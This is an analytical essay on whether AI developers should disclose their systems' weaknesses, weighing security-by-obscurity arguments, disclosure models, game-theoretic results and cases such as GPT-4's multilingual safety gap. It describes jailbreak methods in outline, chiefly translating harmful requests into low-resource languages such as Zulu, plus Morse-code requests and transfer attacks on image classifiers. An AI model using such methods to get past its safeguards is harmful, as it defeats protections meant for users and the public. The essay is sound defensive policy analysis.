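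Developers can also bring requests back into a context where refusals already work. Broomfield and colleagues built a filter in which a model rewrites each input as a plain English instruction before deciding whether to refuse it. This made models refuse significantly more harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones. The rewriting model has to interpret the input at least as well as the model it protects, so the researchers recommend one that is at least as capable. Rewriting doesn't stop jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives if the rewritten request still contains the conflict, because those jailbreaks already work in plain English.

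## What do security principles and formal models say about publishing limits?

A developer who finds that a model refuses harmful requests less reliably in Turkish than in English has to decide whom to tell. A public warning would help users and other developers, but it would also show attackers which language to try.

Cryptographers have long faced a similar problem. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on keeping its design secret, and that it should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "The enemy knows the system being used". Under *Kerckhoffs's principle*, the only secret a cipher needs is its key, a number that users can change whenever they like.

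Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that hiding how a system works can help, because attackers then have to figure that out before they can look for flaws. They object to secrecy as the main protection, which security researchers call *security by obscurity*, because it can give the owner false confidence and it keeps away outsiders who might have found the flaws and reported them.

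### Why a limit makes a poor secret

*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives two reasons for relying on a secret key rather than a secret design. Users can have different keys in different places, so one leak does limited damage. They can also calculate how hard a random key is to guess. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, but nobody can calculate how many tries it would take to guess a secret design.

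A validity limit fails both tests. Changing it takes new data, retraining and retesting, and every copy of the same model has the same limit. It may also be easy to guess, as Russian troops could guess that Ukrainian drones had been trained on few images of striped trucks.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't imply that developers should publish every limit. Kerckhoffs was advising designers on what to build, and cryptographers can now build ciphers that remain secure when everyone knows the design. Nobody can yet build a detector or chatbot that works reliably in all conditions. The Princeton post makes the same allowance for armies. A troopship's captain has to keep its route secret because he has no equivalent of a cipher's key. An army whose drones miss striped trucks has a similar reason to keep that weakness secret until it retrains them.

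A developer can still apply the principle without publishing anything by asking how much damage an opponent who knew every limit could do. If that damage would be unacceptable, the system depends too heavily on its limits staying secret.

### Negative guarantees

Security engineers write down which attacks a system should withstand and under what conditions. They also write down what it does not protect against, in statements that Hall and colleagues call *negative guarantees*. Hall and colleagues think AI researchers have paid too little attention to these statements. They want a description so complete, rather than a list of a few exclusions, that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the system covers it. They acknowledge that this will take time.

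A developer can make a learned system's negative guarantee complete without listing every strange thing that might happen, by describing what the testing covered and disclaiming everything else. The Squad X detector's developers might have written that they had tested it only on people walking upright in plain view and offered no assurance in any other case. That would have covered the somersault, the cardboard box and the fir tree, even if the developers had thought of none of these.

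A statement of what was tested also gives an opponent less help than it might seem to. It shows where the evidence ends, which is not necessarily where the system fails, so a Marine who read it would still have to try the somersault. He would not need to if he had a test report giving the detection rate for somersaults. A developer could therefore publish the scope of the tests and share the measured failure rates only with operators.

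The main weakness of a negative guarantee is that it covers only the written limits, so it would give no warning of a case like the rare European road sign. A developer could also write the guarantee so narrowly that it disclaimed nearly every real use. That might protect the company, but it would do little to help a user decide whether to rely on the system in fog.

### Whom does disclosure help?

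Peter Swire, a law professor, noticed that computer experts and soldiers have opposite slogans. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War poster warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argues that each can be right in its own setting. The answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

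| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

AI limits fall into more than one of these categories. Waymo's snow exclusion is close to the open-source case, because it helps passengers and police more than it helps an opponent. A list of the disguises that defeat a particular drone belongs in the military case, because the drone's own side can fix the problem without telling the public, and the enemy would gain a lot from the list.

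Publishing a chatbot's weakness in Zulu helps attackers, but it also helps other developers, whose models may have the same gap. For cases like this, Swire's table suggests sharing the information among defenders. *Tiered disclosure* follows this idea by giving full limits to those who need them, such as operators and regulators, and less to the public. It works only if the defenders are few enough to tell privately. Swire concludes that public disclosure is most useful when there are many independent users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody with the authority to make them all adopt a fix.

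An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), explains how long a secret is likely to last. Swire imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to his house. It will probably catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it, or sees it happen, will walk round it next time. A hidden defence therefore works best when attackers get few tries, learn little from each, and can't tell one another what they learned. Software meets none of these conditions, since hackers can attack their own copy repeatedly and post the results online. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire said his project asked how far Kerckhoffs's assumption can be generalised beyond cryptography.

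A made-up example shows how much sharing matters. Suppose each try has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a failure in an AI system. An attacker who gets ten tries will find one about 10 per cent of the time. If 100 attackers get ten tries each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.996 per cent, and the others can then copy the method. Chatbot users are like the 100 attackers, except that they often get far more than ten tries each. An army that can test one disguise per drone is closer to the lone attacker, at least until its units share their results.

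Unlike the pit, which is a hidden defence, a validity limit is a hidden weakness. A trespasser who discovers the pit gets hurt, and Swire hears the crash. An opponent who discovers a weakness gets through, and if the system has missed a truck, its owner may not find out that the opponent knows about the weakness.

Swire also notes that a hidden camera stays secret longer than a pit, because an intruder can walk past it without learning anything. A runtime monitor can work like either. A car that stops in front of a box shows onlookers what triggered the stop, so an opponent can map the threshold by moving the box. A monitor that quietly reports odd inputs to the developer reveals much less, though it doesn't prevent the first error.

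The defender can also fill in old pits and dig new ones between attacks. Retraining similarly changes a model's weaknesses, but the developer, like the attacker, may not know where the new ones are and has to test again to find them.

Developers who say that security requires secrecy may have other reasons to want it. Swire's draft predicts that companies with market power and government agencies will hide more than is good for society. In a follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, he treats the wish to beat competitors as a separate motive. A company could withhold a list of the conditions in which its system is weak to keep either attackers or customers from using it.

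### Flaws that are hard to fix

The usual case for openness comes from software, where defenders have an unusually good position. After a researcher reports a flaw, programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches most users automatically. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against assuming that defenders in their field would have all these advantages. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Several researchers who published similar models had defended full publication with arguments borrowed from computer security.

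Shevlane and Dafoe's best counterexample is a 2003 publication in which a researcher with a computer security background showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Owners around the world would have had to replace their locks by hand, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe were discussing research that attackers could misuse, not statements of where a system stops working. Their questions about fixes still apply, and the answers differ a great deal among the weaknesses described in earlier sections:

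| Weakness | Could developers fix it? | How fast could the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A radar model confused by bright reflections | Mostly, by retraining | Fairly fast, if one army controls every copy |
| Radar that gives the same reading for a wooden decoy and a real Shahed | Not without another source of information | Slowly, because it may need new equipment |
| KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups | Partly, since new versions of the attack kept working | Fast for anyone who downloads the new network |
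| Weak refusals in a downloadable chatbot | Partly, with more safety training | Never completely, because old copies stay in use |

The radar model is most like ordinary software. The identical radar readings are more like the master key, because everyone can know about the problem without being able to do much about it.

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask who would learn something new. Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the information but could not have discovered it. This group may be small for a complicated software attack, but it can be very large for the many validity limits that take almost no skill to exploit. Finding the weakness in KataGo took a lot of computing, but Kellin Pelrine then exploited it by hand. A vandal would have had to read about such a weakness, though a hostile state might have found it anyway.

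The nearest precedent they discuss is a 2010 analysis by Shapiro and Siegel of whether a government should publish weaknesses in commercial nuclear power plants. The answer depended on how likely attackers were to know the weaknesses already, and on how well the government could use openness to find and repair weaknesses. Publishing weaknesses without repairing any would help only the attackers.

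Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their framework mostly leaves out accidents. Accidents matter more for validity limits than for the research they had in mind, because most people who take a system outside its tested conditions are not attackers. If a detector fails in fog and nobody can fix it, an officer who knows this can still post a human sentry on foggy nights. Even a weakness that nobody can fix may therefore be worth disclosing, at least to the people who use the system.

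### A game about hiding a defence

These arguments indicate whether secrecy should help or hurt, but not by how much. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied one small case and quantified how much an image-recognition company loses by revealing whether its model has any defence against adversarial examples.

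The attacker in their study can't see or query the company's model, the target. As in RAND's experiment, the attacker calculates the changes to each picture on a substitute, or *surrogate*. Each side chooses only between an ordinary model and a defended model, which has usually been trained to resist such changes. The company chooses the target, and the attacker chooses the surrogate.

Fenaux and colleagues ran nine published attacks on two standard image datasets, using 181 models. On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate matched the target. Previous evaluations used only undefended surrogates, so they underestimated the danger to defended models.

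For each attack, the researchers turned the results into a game. The table gives the attacker's payoffs for an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Each payoff is the percentage of pictures that the target gets wrong:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

These figures include ordinary mistakes. Without any attack, the undefended models got 24.22 per cent of pictures wrong and the defended ones 28.34 per cent, so the defence lowers accuracy somewhat.

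If the company announces an undefended model, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate and the error rate is 58.16 per cent. If it announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41 per cent. A company that announces its choice therefore chooses the defended model.

A secretive company can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let q be the probability that it deploys an undefended model. It wants a value of q that leaves the attacker with nothing to gain from either surrogate, which means that both must give the same expected payoff:

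58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The solution is q = 0.2153, so the company should deploy an undefended model 21.53 per cent of the time and a defended one the rest of the time. Either side of the equation then gives an error rate of 36.07 per cent.

Secrecy therefore saves 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 of the researchers' 5,000 pictures. It helps because a defended surrogate is a little less effective against undefended targets. The company can't use undefended models much more often, because the attacker would then switch to an undefended surrogate.

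Openness made the company worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. The largest loss came from an attack that was not the most effective one available. When the attacker could choose the attack as well as the surrogate, openness left the company 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10, the smaller dataset.

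Hiding a choice helps only when the opponent can't predict it. With the VNI-FGSM attack on CIFAR-10, a defended target made fewer mistakes whichever surrogate model the attacker used, so a sensible company would always deploy a defended model. An attacker could work that out without being told, so announcing the choice would not hurt the company.

### Publish the odds and hide the draw

In their comparison, Fenaux and colleagues let the secretive company choose at random but made the open company commit to a single choice. They acknowledge that, under this rule, openness could at best tie with secrecy.

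Now suppose the company announces that it deploys an undefended model 21.53 per cent of the time, and hides only the random draw that decides which kind is running today. The attacker can choose the best reply to this policy, but both surrogates give 36.07. The company regains the whole advantage of secrecy even though its odds are public.

This is true of every *zero-sum* game between two players, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains that committing in advance to the best random strategy neither helps nor hurts in such a game. That follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The hidden draw serves the same purpose as the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, since the company can make a new draw whenever it likes and can calculate its value.

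It can also calculate the cost of a leak. If the attacker learns the draw every time, the attacker always matches it, and the average error rate becomes

0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 41.09 per cent

Compared with openly using a defended model every time, secrecy gains 0.34 points when it works and loses 4.68 when it fails, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below about 7 per cent. Using undefended models less often would shrink the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so this threshold would stay the same. Opponents have many ways of learning about a system, so many companies would do better to use the defended model and say so.

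Real conflicts are often not zero-sum. A company also cares about accuracy on ordinary pictures, which may not matter to the attacker. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes that the security games it studies, in which a defender has to protect several targets, are generally not zero-sum. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (2017) finds that secrecy and public commitment each have advantages, depending on the payoffs. Outside zero-sum games, a defender therefore can't assume that publishing its odds works exactly as well as keeping them secret.

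The study is also only indirect evidence about validity limits, because Fenaux and colleagues tested whether to reveal a defence, which a company can switch on or off at random. A developer can't do that with a limit, such as whether a detector works in fog, because it is a fact about how the system performs.

A developer could, however, have two detectors with different limits. In an invented example, detector A misses 60 per cent of intruders in fog and 10 per cent in glare, and detector B does the reverse. An opponent who can create either condition and knows which detector is in use will get past it 60 per cent of the time. If the developer installs one at random and keeps the draw secret, the opponent succeeds 35 per cent of the time with either condition:

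0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 per cent

The developer could publish both detectors' limits in full without changing that result. Operators could use the published limits if someone told them which detector their robot had. An opponent who captured one robot could learn which detector it had, but would not learn which detector the next robot had.

This arrangement has drawbacks that the calculation omits. The developer has to build two good detectors, and dividing one set of training data between them could make each easier to fool, as it did in RAND's experiment. Two detectors trained on similar pictures may also share a weakness, and then choosing one at random would not help. If a robot has room for both, running them together would usually be better than choosing between them. If their errors were independent, an intruder in fog would get past both only 6 per cent of the time, though the pair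 would raise more false alarms.

### When secrecy hurts the party that keeps it

Another worry about openness is that people will change their behaviour to suit a published rule. Hall and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the economists' saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a bank reveals how it scores loans, for example, applicants may open and close credit cards to raise their scores. Hall and colleagues think this is a real difference between AI and ordinary security, where publishing a design does not by itself make the system less useful.

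Keeping the rule secret doesn't stop applicants from doing this. They ask friends who got loans, read advice online and guess. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens next. They compared a bank that publishes its rule with one that hides it, when both have designed the rule to allow for people adjusting their applications. They call the difference in error rates the *price of opacity*:

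price of opacity = error when applicants guess the rule − error when they know it

A positive price means that secrecy made the bank's decisions worse. A simple case, similar to one in the paper, shows why. Suppose applicants' true scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Everyone with a true score of at least 0 will repay. Any applicant can raise their score by up to 2 points if that seems likely to get them a loan, so the bank sets the pass mark at 2. If the pass mark is public, everyone who will repay can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

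Now suppose the bank hides the pass mark, which is 2, and applicants guess 1.9. Those with true scores between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores to 1.9 and are rejected. Those between 1.9 and 2 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and are rejected too. Only 0.6 per cent of people have true scores between 1.9 and 2, but the bank now wrongly rejects 47.7 per cent of all applicants. If applicants guess 2.1 instead, only those with true scores between 0 and 0.1 give up, and the bank wrongly rejects about 4 per cent.

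A tiny mistake about the rule can lead to a large error because people aim only for the pass mark. Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule increases the bank's error rate (a positive "price of opacity") whenever the share of people who would get a different decision under the guessed rule than under the known one is more than twice the bank's error rate with an open rule.

They also ran simulations with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an online lending site. When each simulated applicant had only a few past decisions to learn from, hiding the rule lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096 past decisions, far more than any real applicant is likely to see. When applicants had little information, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the good applicants whom an open rule would have accepted. Applicants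 with few connections to other borrowers were especially disadvantaged.

The bank does worse because it no longer knows how people will respond to its rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that it could learn a good rule if it knew what applicants believed, but a bank that hides its rule usually can't find this out. They also found cases in which the price of opacity was negative, meaning that hiding the rule helped. Their result is a reason to be cautious about relying on secrecy, but it doesn't prove that openness is always better.

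Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a decision-maker that keeps updating its rule while people see only the old versions, as when college applicants look up earlier years' cut-off scores. In the model, people respond to an average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. In some settings, hiding the current rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other settings, the factor depends on how many different kinds of applicant can make themselves look the same. A typical college might do much better than these worst cases.

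In the pass-mark example, the extra mistakes caused by hiding the pass mark all fall on people who deserved a loan, and hiding it lets in no more bad borrowers than publishing it does. The result therefore applies best to systems that honest people also have to adapt to, such as a chatbot's misuse classifier. A nurse whose question about medication gets blocked may reword it without knowing what was wrong and get blocked again, so publishing more about what the classifier covers might save both her and the developer some trouble. A robot guarding a camp has few honest users trying to get past it, and its owner benefits when intruders guess wrong about what it can detect.

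## What has happened when limits were published or kept secret?

A few cases show how these arguments have worked out in practice. GPT-4 is the most relevant, because OpenAI published one of its validity limits and outside researchers measured the weakness beyond that limit in October 2023.

### A footnote about English

OpenAI published the limit in a footnote on page 61 of its *GPT-4 System Card*. It wrote that it had designed, built and tested its safety measures mainly in English and from a US-centric point of view. It had some evidence that they carried over to other languages, but "they have not been robustly tested for multilingual performance". The card dates from March 2023, but the current edition mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator released that autumn, so the footnote's original wording may have been slightly different.

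The footnote showed where testing had stopped, but it was a poor guide to what would go wrong beyond that point. Its only example of an error was a safety measure misclassifying harmless text as hate speech, so a company that read it before launching a product in Zulu would have prepared for too much blocking. The more serious problem was too little blocking, since GPT-4 engaged with about half of the harmful requests researchers gave it in Zulu.

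Yong and colleagues don't seem to have needed the footnote, since they cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 only in general terms. They built on earlier research into mismatched generalization and used Google Translate, which covered 77 languages with little training data. It charged two cents per 1,000 characters, so translating a 100-character request into all 12 of their test languages cost about 2.4 cents. They told OpenAI before publishing, then disclosed the weakness in full because they thought anyone determined to get past the safeguards would eventually find it.

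Two other teams reported similar findings at about the same time. One of them, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), did not use the footnote in OpenAI's report, but took 15 harmful prompts from the report and translated them into 30 languages for *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*.

Three teams found the same gap almost at once, so secrecy probably wouldn't have hidden it for long. This evidence is incomplete, because people who misuse chatbots don't cite their sources the way academics do. One of them may have got the idea from the footnote without anyone knowing.

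Secrecy would also have left companies already using GPT-4 for translation and language teaching without a warning, and even a vague one was useful to them. But the footnote did not lead to a quick repair. Yong's and Deng's teams both tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which came out three months after the card, and the gap was still there. Publishing measured failure rates may have put more pressure on OpenAI. By 2025 its newer model GPT-4o did far better on the same requests in Bengali, although outsiders can't tell how much the research contributed.

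In the card, OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests in Morse code that it refused in plain English, and thanks Shane Jones, a software engineer outside the company who had already made this public. OpenAI could no longer keep the limit secret and could only decide whether to confirm it.

### Attacks before and after a software flaw becomes public

The data on ordinary software are much better. Security companies record attacks on millions of computers, and public databases record when each flaw became known. A flaw that attackers exploit before that date is called a *zero-day*.

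Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used data from 11 million computers whose owners agreed to share it with the antivirus company Symantec. They started with known flaws, identified malicious files that exploited each one, and looked up when those files first appeared on any of the computers. If a file appeared before the flaw became public, they counted a zero-day attack. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited before they became public, and nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of them.

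Before disclosure, attacks on the flaws lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 flaws studied affected fewer than 1,000 of 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose up to 100,000-fold. While the flaws were secret, a few victims had almost no defence for most of a year. Publication exposed many more people to attack but also let them start protecting themselves.

The 100,000-fold rise is the largest in the study rather than a typical one. Some of it may come from repackaged copies of the same malicious files, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains all of it. Attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, so the study can't show what happens when somebody publishes a flaw that no attacker has found.

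Most published flaws attract little attention. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 75,807 flaws, of which only 3,164, or about 4 per cent, had public attack code. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), attackers never use many of the flaws that have public attack code, and many attacks rely on unpublished code.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared two ways of disclosing a software flaw, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. In *full disclosure*, the person who finds the flaw tells everyone at once. In *limited disclosure*, the finder first tells the software's maker or security companies, so that they can prepare.

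Full disclosure made attacks start and end earlier and spread them to more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same as under limited disclosure. In the LSE Business Review, the two researchers explain that attackers move on when an attack stops working, so the earlier end suggests that defenders put countermeasures in place sooner. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

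Equal numbers of attacks may not cause equal harm, because an alert can record a failed attempt. Early attempts are more likely to succeed, since fewer firms have protected themselves. Full disclosure also had a greater effect when many other flaws became public at the same time, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. A developer who publishes a long list of limits on one day could similarly overwork the people who have to respond.

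Developers can disclose a flaw even by repairing it quietly. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching a publicly known flaw reduced attacks, but patching an unannounced one caused a spike in attacks that gradually declined. The spike likely occurs because attackers can compare the old program with the new one, see what changed, and attack users who haven't installed the patch yet.

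Waiting for a patch before publishing a flaw also protects people less than it used to. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's estimates that the first attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 average at about seven days before the patch. These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they don't show that attackers find most flaws first. But they do mean that attackers may already be using an unpublished flaw.

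### Does publicity speed up repairs?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared how quickly companies released patches with and without public disclosure. Disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Companies also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly when the disclosure did not come from CERT, a centre that coordinates such reports. The speed of a fix may therefore depend partly on who publishes the weakness.

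Suppose a secret flaw attracts *a* attacks a day and takes *T* days to repair. Disclosure multiplies the daily attacks by *k* and makes the repair *s* times as fast. The number of attacks before the repair is then

secret: a × T

public: (k ÷ s) × a × T

Disclosure reduces the number of attacks only if *k* is smaller than *s*. If the chance of a patch stays constant from day to day, the 2010 result makes *s* about 2.5, so a repair that would have taken 100 days takes about 40. The other numbers in this table are invented.

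| | Attacks a day | Days until repair | Attacks before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw stays secret | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Published, and attacks double | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Published, and attacks rise tenfold | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |

Faster repair can make up for a moderate rise in attacks, but not for the largest rises that Bilge and Dumitras found. If no attacker knows about the flaw, *a* is zero while it stays secret, so publishing it can only add attacks. The developer usually doesn't know whether an attacker has already found it.

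How much someone publishes also matters. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited and found that releasing working attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies hurry to fix the problem (Help Net Security, *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*).

This is compatible with the 2010 study, which was about announcing flaws. Announcing a flaw may create most of the pressure to repair it, while publishing working code mainly helps attackers. That fits with publishing the scope of an AI system's tests but sharing the measured failure rates only with operators.

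### Retraining is harder than patching

The software figures depend on somebody being able to repair the flaw. A patch usually changes a limited part of a program, and programmers can check that the old attack no longer works. Retraining changes a large share of a model's internal numbers at once, and no single number corresponds to "Zulu" or "fog" the way a faulty line of code corresponds to a bug.

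Deng's team tried to reduce the gap in safety between languages by having ChatGPT generate safety examples in several languages and then training it on them. Their reported results are averages across nine languages other than English.

| Type of request | Unsafe replies before | Unsafe replies after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 10.19% | about 4% | 61% |
| Harmful request with a published jailbreak prompt | 80.92% | about 60% | 26% |

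Retraining removed most of the unsafe replies to plain requests, but only about a quarter when the researchers added a jailbreak prompt. It therefore did more to protect ordinary users from coming across unsafe answers by accident than to stop deliberate attackers. Deng and colleagues also found a trade-off between safety and usefulness. These results come from one method and a 2023 model, and developers have since become much better at this kind of retraining. But even now, retraining rarely provides as much assurance as a good software patch.

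Zhang and colleagues at RAND are more optimistic about defending against individual attacks. They write that once someone has detected an attack, it is often trivial to update a model against that specific example. Their radar experiment fits this claim, but variations on an attack can still work, as they did against the repaired KataGo.

In software, the usual compromise between publishing a weakness and keeping it secret is *coordinated disclosure*. As Hall and colleagues describe it, the finder warns the developer privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes. This is harder to apply to an AI system if retraining only reduces a weakness, because nobody can say when it is fixed, and a developer could use that to postpone publication indefinitely. A fixed deadline would prevent this, but it might pass while the weakness was still serious.

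One advantage of retraining over patching is that it probably reveals less. An attacker can sometimes find a flaw by comparing two versions of a program, but can't tell from millions of slightly changed model weights which weakness the developer was trying to remove. An attacker who can query both versions of the model can still compare their answers. If the new version refuses requests in Hmong that the old one answered, the old one probably had a weakness there, and people may still be running downloaded copies of it.

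Users also need time to adjust, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that training personnel takes weeks, much longer than updating software. That delay matters more when retraining the model can't remove a weakness, because operators then have to learn when not to trust the system.

### Radar foil and settings kept for war

Armies have kept their systems' limits secret for much longer than software companies have, but there is little public data on how well the secrecy worked. The best-known example is the metal foil that Britain and Germany developed in the Second World War to confuse radar. An aircraft drops thousands of strips cut to about half the radar's wavelength. Strips of that length reflect radar strongly, so a cloud of them can hide real aircraft or look like extra ones.

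By the usual account, Britain and Germany had both worked out by 1942 that foil strips dropped from aircraft could confuse radar, and each held the strips back for fear that the other would copy them. Copying would be easy, since the strips fall to the ground where anyone can pick them up. Britain first used them in July 1943, when it bombed Hamburg.

Using the foil meant revealing a weakness that both sides' radars shared. Neither side had a quick fix, and the enemy could exploit the weakness immediately, so in the formula *k* was large and *s* was close to one. Waiting therefore made sense for whichever side had more to lose from foil.

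But each side was hiding something that the other already knew. German secrecy reportedly also discouraged work on a remedy, which left radar operators unprepared when the strips came down. Developers who tell only a few people about an AI system's weakness run a similar risk, because the engineers who could reduce that weakness may never hear about it.

Zhang and colleagues think speed mattered most in the wartime contest over radio and radar, in which each side kept defeating the other's devices. An army had to notice quickly that the enemy had defeated a device, take it out of use and issue something new. Secrecy doesn't help with any of those steps, although it can delay the need for them.

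The US military still keeps some equipment settings, called *wartime reserve modes*, unused in peacetime so that opponents can't study them in advance. For example, a radar could have frequencies that its crew never uses where an enemy might be listening. Secrecy suits these settings because the crew can switch to one at once and may be able to switch to another if the enemy works it out, but operators can't switch validity limits this way.

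RAND tested the nearest AI equivalent, a set of spare models each trained on part of the data. Zhang and colleagues think this defence generally does more harm than good unless the developer has unlimited data.

Keeping a reserve setting hidden also has a drawback. Crews can't test it freely on exercises, so the range of conditions in which it has been validated will probably be smaller than for the everyday setting. Its own side, like the enemy, may therefore not know where it fails.

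The Pentagon's weapons-testing office has issued restricted editions of some reports alongside public ones. Critics have objected that this hides poor performance from the public as well as from enemies. The same finding can matter to both groups. An enemy could exploit a radar's failure rate against decoys, for example, and taxpayers could use it to judge whether the military should buy more of the radars.

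This is a real example of tiered disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the tiers work. Judging that would require knowing what adversaries would have done with the withheld pages. Adversaries can also develop some countermeasures, such as the stripes on Russian trucks, without such a report.

### HAWK, withdrawn within a day

Publication worked very differently for HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as an experimental system that an international team designed to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. NIST, the US standards institute, was considering it as a standard.

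On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it.

The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), they had confirmed that the attack roughly halves the *block size* needed to recover an equivalent secret key. Block size measures how hard the attacker's calculation is, and the number of steps rises roughly exponentially with it. If an attack had needed 2¹²⁸ steps, halving the block size would cut that to about 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion times fewer.

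Publishing the result did almost no damage, because no product in use depended on HAWK. In the formula, *a* stayed at zero however much *k* rose. Withdrawing HAWK removed the problem completely, and NIST could continue with other candidates. Anthropic thanked HAWK's designers for helping to verify the result, so the publication didn't take them by surprise.

The HAWK case is good evidence for publishing designs and inviting attacks before anyone relies on a system, but weaker evidence about systems already in use. If banks and governments had spent ten years building HAWK into their software, the same announcement would have started a race between attackers and the people replacing it. Two years of openness had also failed to expose the flaw, and the outcome depended on the finder reporting it, since a hostile one could have waited until HAWK became a standard.

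Anthropic published a second result on the same day, an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Nobody could replace AES in a day, but the attack does not work on the full version, and Anthropic wrote that neither result currently affected any production system. A weakness in a widely used system can therefore be safe to publish if attackers can't yet exploit it.

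Few AI systems are in HAWK's position when their limits become public. Developers usually publish a system card when a model goes on sale, and a car's operational design domain (ODD) describes vehicles already on the road. The Squad X detector was closer to HAWK because it was a prototype that no squad depended on, and describing its failure in a book years later probably endangered nobody.

### What disclosure lets people do

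The software formula leaves out something that matters more for AI limits, which is that people can protect themselves without a repair. Let *v* be the share of attacks that still succeed once users know about a weakness and take precautions. Disclosure then reduces successful attacks if

k × v ÷ s < 1

Suppose a guard robot misses intruders in fog and nobody can fix it, so *s* is 1. If its owner posts human sentries on foggy nights and they stop 80 per cent of the intruders the robot would miss, *v* is 0.2. Attacks in fog could rise almost fivefold before the owner was worse off. If the owner has no sentries to post, *v* is 1 and any rise in attacks leaves the owner worse off.

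Telling only the owner would work even better, because the sentries would be in place and attackers would learn nothing new. The developer of a chatbot with a billion users can't restrict the information this way.

The cases differ mostly in these quantities. For foil, *k* was large and there was no quick repair or good precaution, which favoured secrecy until one side decided it had more to gain than to lose. For the GPT-4 footnote, *k* was probably close to 1, because the gap was easy to find without it. Publishing the footnote therefore did little harm, but it did less good than it might have because it warned users about the wrong kind of error.

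The risk of accidents strengthens the case for disclosing a system's limits, because publishing a warning doesn't make accidents more frequent. For a system that few people want to attack, such as the railway inspection system, preventing accidents probably matters more than anything else.

None of these studies measured how attacks on an AI system change after its developer publishes its validity limits. The software results are a guide to what might happen, but the values of *k* could be very different for a limit that anyone can guess or that takes no skill to exploit.

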